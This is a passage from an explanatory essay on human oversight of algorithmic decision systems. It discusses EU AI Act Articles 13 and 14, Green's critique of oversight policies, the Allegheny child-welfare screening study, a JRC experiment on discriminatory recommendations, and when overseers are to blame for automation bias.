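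Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Confirming separately may be important, because a second person watching the same screen did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

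As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Commission originally expected the rules for high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

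One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These are supposed to give companies a recognised way to comply, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the reform, arguing that it mostly provided more time.

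### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

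Suppose a city is afraid to let a program stop people's benefits automatically. Requiring an official to approve each decision makes the program easier to defend, even if the official has ten seconds per case and approves nearly everything. If a family wrongly loses its benefits, the city can blame the official, and the vendor can say its product only made a recommendation. Hindi (2025), in a news item in *Green*, quotes a source as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

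The second flaw can exist even if overseers catch some mistakes. Suppose a program makes 300 harmful mistakes a year and officials catch 100 of them. If the city would have used the program anyway, oversight prevented 100 mistakes. If the city adopted the program only because officials would be checking it, the oversight policy helped cause the other 200. Those 200 should then be compared with the number of mistakes officials would make without the program.

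Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. A city would have to test whether officials catch the program's mistakes, in much the same way as the experiments in earlier sections did, and not just promise that an official will check each case.

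Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Green, but later work answers parts of the argument. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older rule in European data-protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The older rule seems to require only that a person take part in the decision. Article 14 requires systems to be "effectively overseen", so an official who approves everything would not be enough. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight laws only require a person to be present. However, the same paper acknowledges that effective oversight is hard to define without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Until regulators set a threshold and test people against it, a deployer could have a trained overseer, a stop button and a clear manual, and still catch few errors.

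Oversight may also have purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links it to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A refused applicant may well want a person to hear their case. But that wish is a reason to have someone who can listen and change the decision, which is a different job from approving hundreds of recommendations a day.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

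Much of the evidence that people make poor overseers comes from low-stakes experiments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) instead studied real child welfare decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a program gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the program also marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

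A technical fault made some of the program's inputs wrong, often because a database query returned zero. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and what they had done, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction.

Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the program marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They also often caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the screeners were right to be concerned, although the outcome is known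 only for cases they investigated. There was less evidence that they corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The screeners did this without being able to simulate the program. They saw a score but no explanation or list of inputs. But they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

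These results do not show that the screeners recognised the scores as wrong. Screeners who gave the score some weight but otherwise relied on the call and the records would have produced the same pattern. They did not ignore the program, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases after it was introduced, up from 58% before. Yet they apparently corrected many individual cases without discovering the fault in the database. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to do both, because the first duty includes detecting "dysfunctions".

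The researchers think that an explanation listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, as a screener could have noticed a zero for a family with a long history. It might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, and they would then have missed more of the underestimated risks. The study can't show whether an explanation would have helped, because every screener saw the same kind of display.

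### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

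About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" random forest that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both. The generic forest strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told people which forest they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each fact about an applicant counted toward the recommendation, so "Male" might have two pluses next to it.

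People followed the generic forest, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men with similar qualifications. The fair forest removed this preference, while the generic one led them to favour men. The generic forest also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants did not follow either forest closely. Even when a forest rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, but it still shifted their choices towards men, so a regulator who counted only overrides would miss this effect.

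Unlike the screeners, these professionals saw only the facts about each applicant that the generic forest used, so they had little basis for correcting a particular recommendation, except by discounting gender and nationality. They also had a financial reason not to do that. The generic forests predicted performance correctly for 91% to 92% of applicants and the fair ones for 84.5%, and most participants would have earned more by following either. The experiment therefore partly measured whether people would give up money to avoid discriminating against strangers. In interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

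People did not correct the bias when they were shown its source, just as seeing the coefficients did not help people correct apartment prices. Here, though, the researchers had told them about the fault, so they did not have to find it themselves. Knowing where a system fails is of little use if people have no instruction or incentive to act on it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but does not specify when they should. In a summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

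### When an overseer is to blame

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two ways an overseer can be at fault for letting a mistake through. In weak automation bias, the person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it. They compare this to negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has looked at the evidence and follows the system anyway, which they call deference. They consider deference wrong in high-stakes work because the person gives up both their independence and their duty to exercise judgment.

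Their example of deference is a loan officer who thinks a small-business owner with an irregular income is likely to repay, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but accepts the rating because the AI is usually right.

A sceptic could reply that it is reasonable to defer to a system with a better record than your own. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that people can trust a system more than it deserves whether or not they are confident in themselves. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. The experts dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's 67 times, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Deference can therefore do harm, but the experiment doesn't show that the experts could have known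 at the time which changes would be mistakes. The loan officer is easier to blame, because the officer knew of a specific reason to distrust the rating.

For either kind of bias, they require that the evidence against the system be accessible in practice, meaning that someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it with reasonable effort. If the workload makes checking impossible, they do not count the error as automation bias. They also treat cases of institutional pressure separately, such as doctors who follow a prescribing system because departing from it could damage their careers. In both situations, much of the blame seems to belong to whoever set the workload or created the pressure.

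By this standard, a clerk is not negligent for missing a fault that appears only when someone combines paths from several trees in a forest, even if the lender has printed all 100 trees. Publishing a model's structure does not make a fault accessible to someone who can't find it in the time available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related condition, that it should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it, and the clerk meets neither part of that condition.

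If the instructions state that the forest is usually wrong about applicants with no debts, and the clerk has the time and authority to send those cases to a colleague, the clerk is careless to accept the forest's refusal of such an applicant without checking it. If the supplier knew about the problem and left it out of the instructions, the supplier is at fault.
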